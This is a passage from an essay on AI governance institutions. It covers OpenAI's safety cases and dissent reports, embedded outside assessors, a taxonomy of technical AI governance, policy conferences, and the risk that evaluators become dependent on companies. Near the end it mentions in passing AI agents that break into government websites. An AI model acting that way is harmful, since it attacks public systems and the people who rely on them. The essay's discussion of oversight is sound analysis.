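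The dissent report resembles the risk case, which defence authorities considered as a replacement for the safety case and rejected. OpenAI instead uses the dissent report to check the safety case. The idea can still be useful in this changed form, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the reports change decisions until the company publishes some of them.

There is still no outside regulator. OpenAI's training teams have to persuade OpenAI's own leaders, who also want the model, whereas an offshore operator must persuade an official who can refuse permission. The guidelines do call for auditors to have enough access to check the argument. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that people from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company. It also sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes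 and publication. These assessors are more independent than employees, but the company invited them and could presumably choose not to invite them again.

Safety cases have changed a research agenda and a leading developer's written procedures, so they meet the test for success better than most ideas that have crossed between the fields. There does not yet seem to be a public example of a safety case stopping a training run or a release.

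### Technical AI governance

Some researchers have tried to build a joint field called technical AI governance, which is technical work done to inform, carry out or enforce the governance of AI. The computer scientist Anka Reuel and the governance researcher Ben Bucknall led more than 30 experts in mapping its open problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the European think tank interface, sets out their taxonomy, which combines six capacities with four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment.

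| Capacity | What it means | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects | Keeping test questions out of training data |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems without exposing secrets or private data | Giving auditors a safe way to examine a training dataset |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Proving that a developer trained a model on the data it named |
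| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Preventing attackers from copying a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning policy aims into technical specifications | Deciding which computation counts towards a threshold |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how AI develops and spreads | Collecting reports of incidents that companies keep private |

The taxonomy helps each side find out what the other needs. A lawyer might draft a rule that applies to "the model the developer tested". Under the taxonomy's verification category, an engineer would point out that users often cannot tell which version of a model has answered them. At the 2026 policy conference where Chin spoke, Bucknall explained that companies may switch between versions, run a cheaper one at busy times, or update the model without notice. The lawyer could then require the developer to identify the version, and the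 engineer would know that someone needs a way to prove that the identification is correct.

Such exchanges need to go in both directions. In his talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall uses compute thresholds as an example. Engineers can propose several ways to count computation, but each brings a different number of models under the rule. Policymakers have to say how many models they want to cover, and the engineers may then have to revise how they count. He thinks this back-and-forth is hard to organise, and that people too often imagine expertise flowing only from engineers to officials.

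He also cites an index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, of how much developers disclose. Companies scored an average of 89% for disclosing their models' abilities, 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for effects on society. Companies may know little about those effects themselves, but either way, lawmakers get the least information about how models have affected people.

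In at least some areas, researchers have focused on assessment and neglected the other capacities. Pozniak and Sania used the taxonomy to sort work on foreign policy and found that the few relevant papers were overwhelmingly about assessment. One reason may be that a student can run a benchmark on a public model but needs a company's cooperation to study access, verification or security.

The field has its own workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held first in Vancouver in 2025 and then in Seoul in 2026, where Pozniak and Sania presented their paper. Since 2024, ICML has also accepted position papers, which puts governance arguments where machine-learning researchers will see them and partly offsets arXiv's stricter rules. Both the 2024 paper by Reuel, Lisa Soder and colleagues on technical gaps in policy and Wallach and colleagues' paper on social-science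 measurement appeared in this track. Soder, a policy researcher, worked with Reuel again on the taxonomy, a small example of joint authorship that lasted beyond one project.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held a conference since 2025. It accepts work on safety, ethics and governance, and its 2026 programme included the paper by Feakins and colleagues and the co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller. Researchers who measure or criticise the separation therefore have a place to publish, but a combined programme does not show that researchers from different fields attend each other's sessions or cite each other afterwards.

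FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, organises policy meetings in Washington with three think tanks. It reports more than 150 participants in 2025 and more than 200 in 2026. Some of the talks were useful to both communities. In 2026, for example, Reuel discussed an AI agent that screens people for public benefits with a reported accuracy of 90%. Given the statistical uncertainty, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 100%, so an agency with 1,000 applicants might expect 100 mistakes and get as many as 280.

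*Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* also mentions laws that speakers discussed, but these are not evidence of the meetings' influence. Congressman Bill Foster was already promoting a bill on tracking the location of AI chips at the 2025 meeting, and New York's RAISE Act was already before the legislature when its sponsor spoke there. To show that the meetings had an effect, FAR.AI would need to identify a clause that changed, or a project that began, because two people had met.

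### The costs of bringing people together

Institutions that depend on companies may become reluctant to criticise them. The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Burnham could only ask developers to be open with it. The institute's website advertises a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to judge. A separate state laboratory for biological threats will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits cost a company less than their face value, but a laboratory that plans its work around them will find them hard to give up. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

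Developers can refuse to give evaluators access to their models. The European Commission has a legal right to request access, so an evaluator it appoints depends less on the developer's goodwill. More public money, such as the extra £120 million the same plan gives the UK institute, doesn't address the power to refuse access. Nor does the reply that outsiders who refuse to cooperate see nothing.

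A second danger is that an institution represents only one side of a disagreement. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk helped create many of these bodies, and some donors support both research and fellowships. If officials meet only engineers from this community, they may mistake its priorities for those of the whole field. The EU's drafting process and the nomination of experts by many governments bring in more views but slow the work. The taxonomy also warns against expecting technical tools to solve political problems, and describes its field as one part of a larger effort.

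These institutions also rely heavily on a few people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and led the Code's working group on technical measures. Reuel was a vice-chair of the Code's governance group, led the work on the taxonomy and spoke at FAR.AI's 2026 meeting. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair of the governance group, co-wrote the 2023 paper on evaluations for extreme risks and the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues. If such people share a blind spot, it can appear in several documents that look independent, and maps of co-authorship cannot reveal it.

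OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 illustrates how exposed such people can be. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues say they had worked within the company's norms for cooperating with outside safety organisations, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions were circulating. OpenAI's work on safety cases continued without them, which suggests that written procedures can outlast the people who introduced them. They also ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outsiders. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors, published the following month, cover conversations with employees, but only for that programme.

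Governments can also change an institution's purpose. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which moved it further from ethics research. Ministers can redirect it again without passing a law because it is part of a government department. It has still kept testing models and publishing research under three prime ministers from two parties, and Burnham publicly credited Rishi Sunak, a political opponent, with founding it. CAISI has been through one change of administration and has lost its original name, part of its mission and, at least for now, its public reports.

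A law could protect such a body better, for example by giving it a permanent duty to publish its methods. But it could also fix the body's tasks for years, and a list written in 2023 would probably not have included agents that break into government websites. The EU avoided part of this problem by putting the duty to evaluate models in the AI Act and the technical detail in a code of practice that experts can revise more easily.
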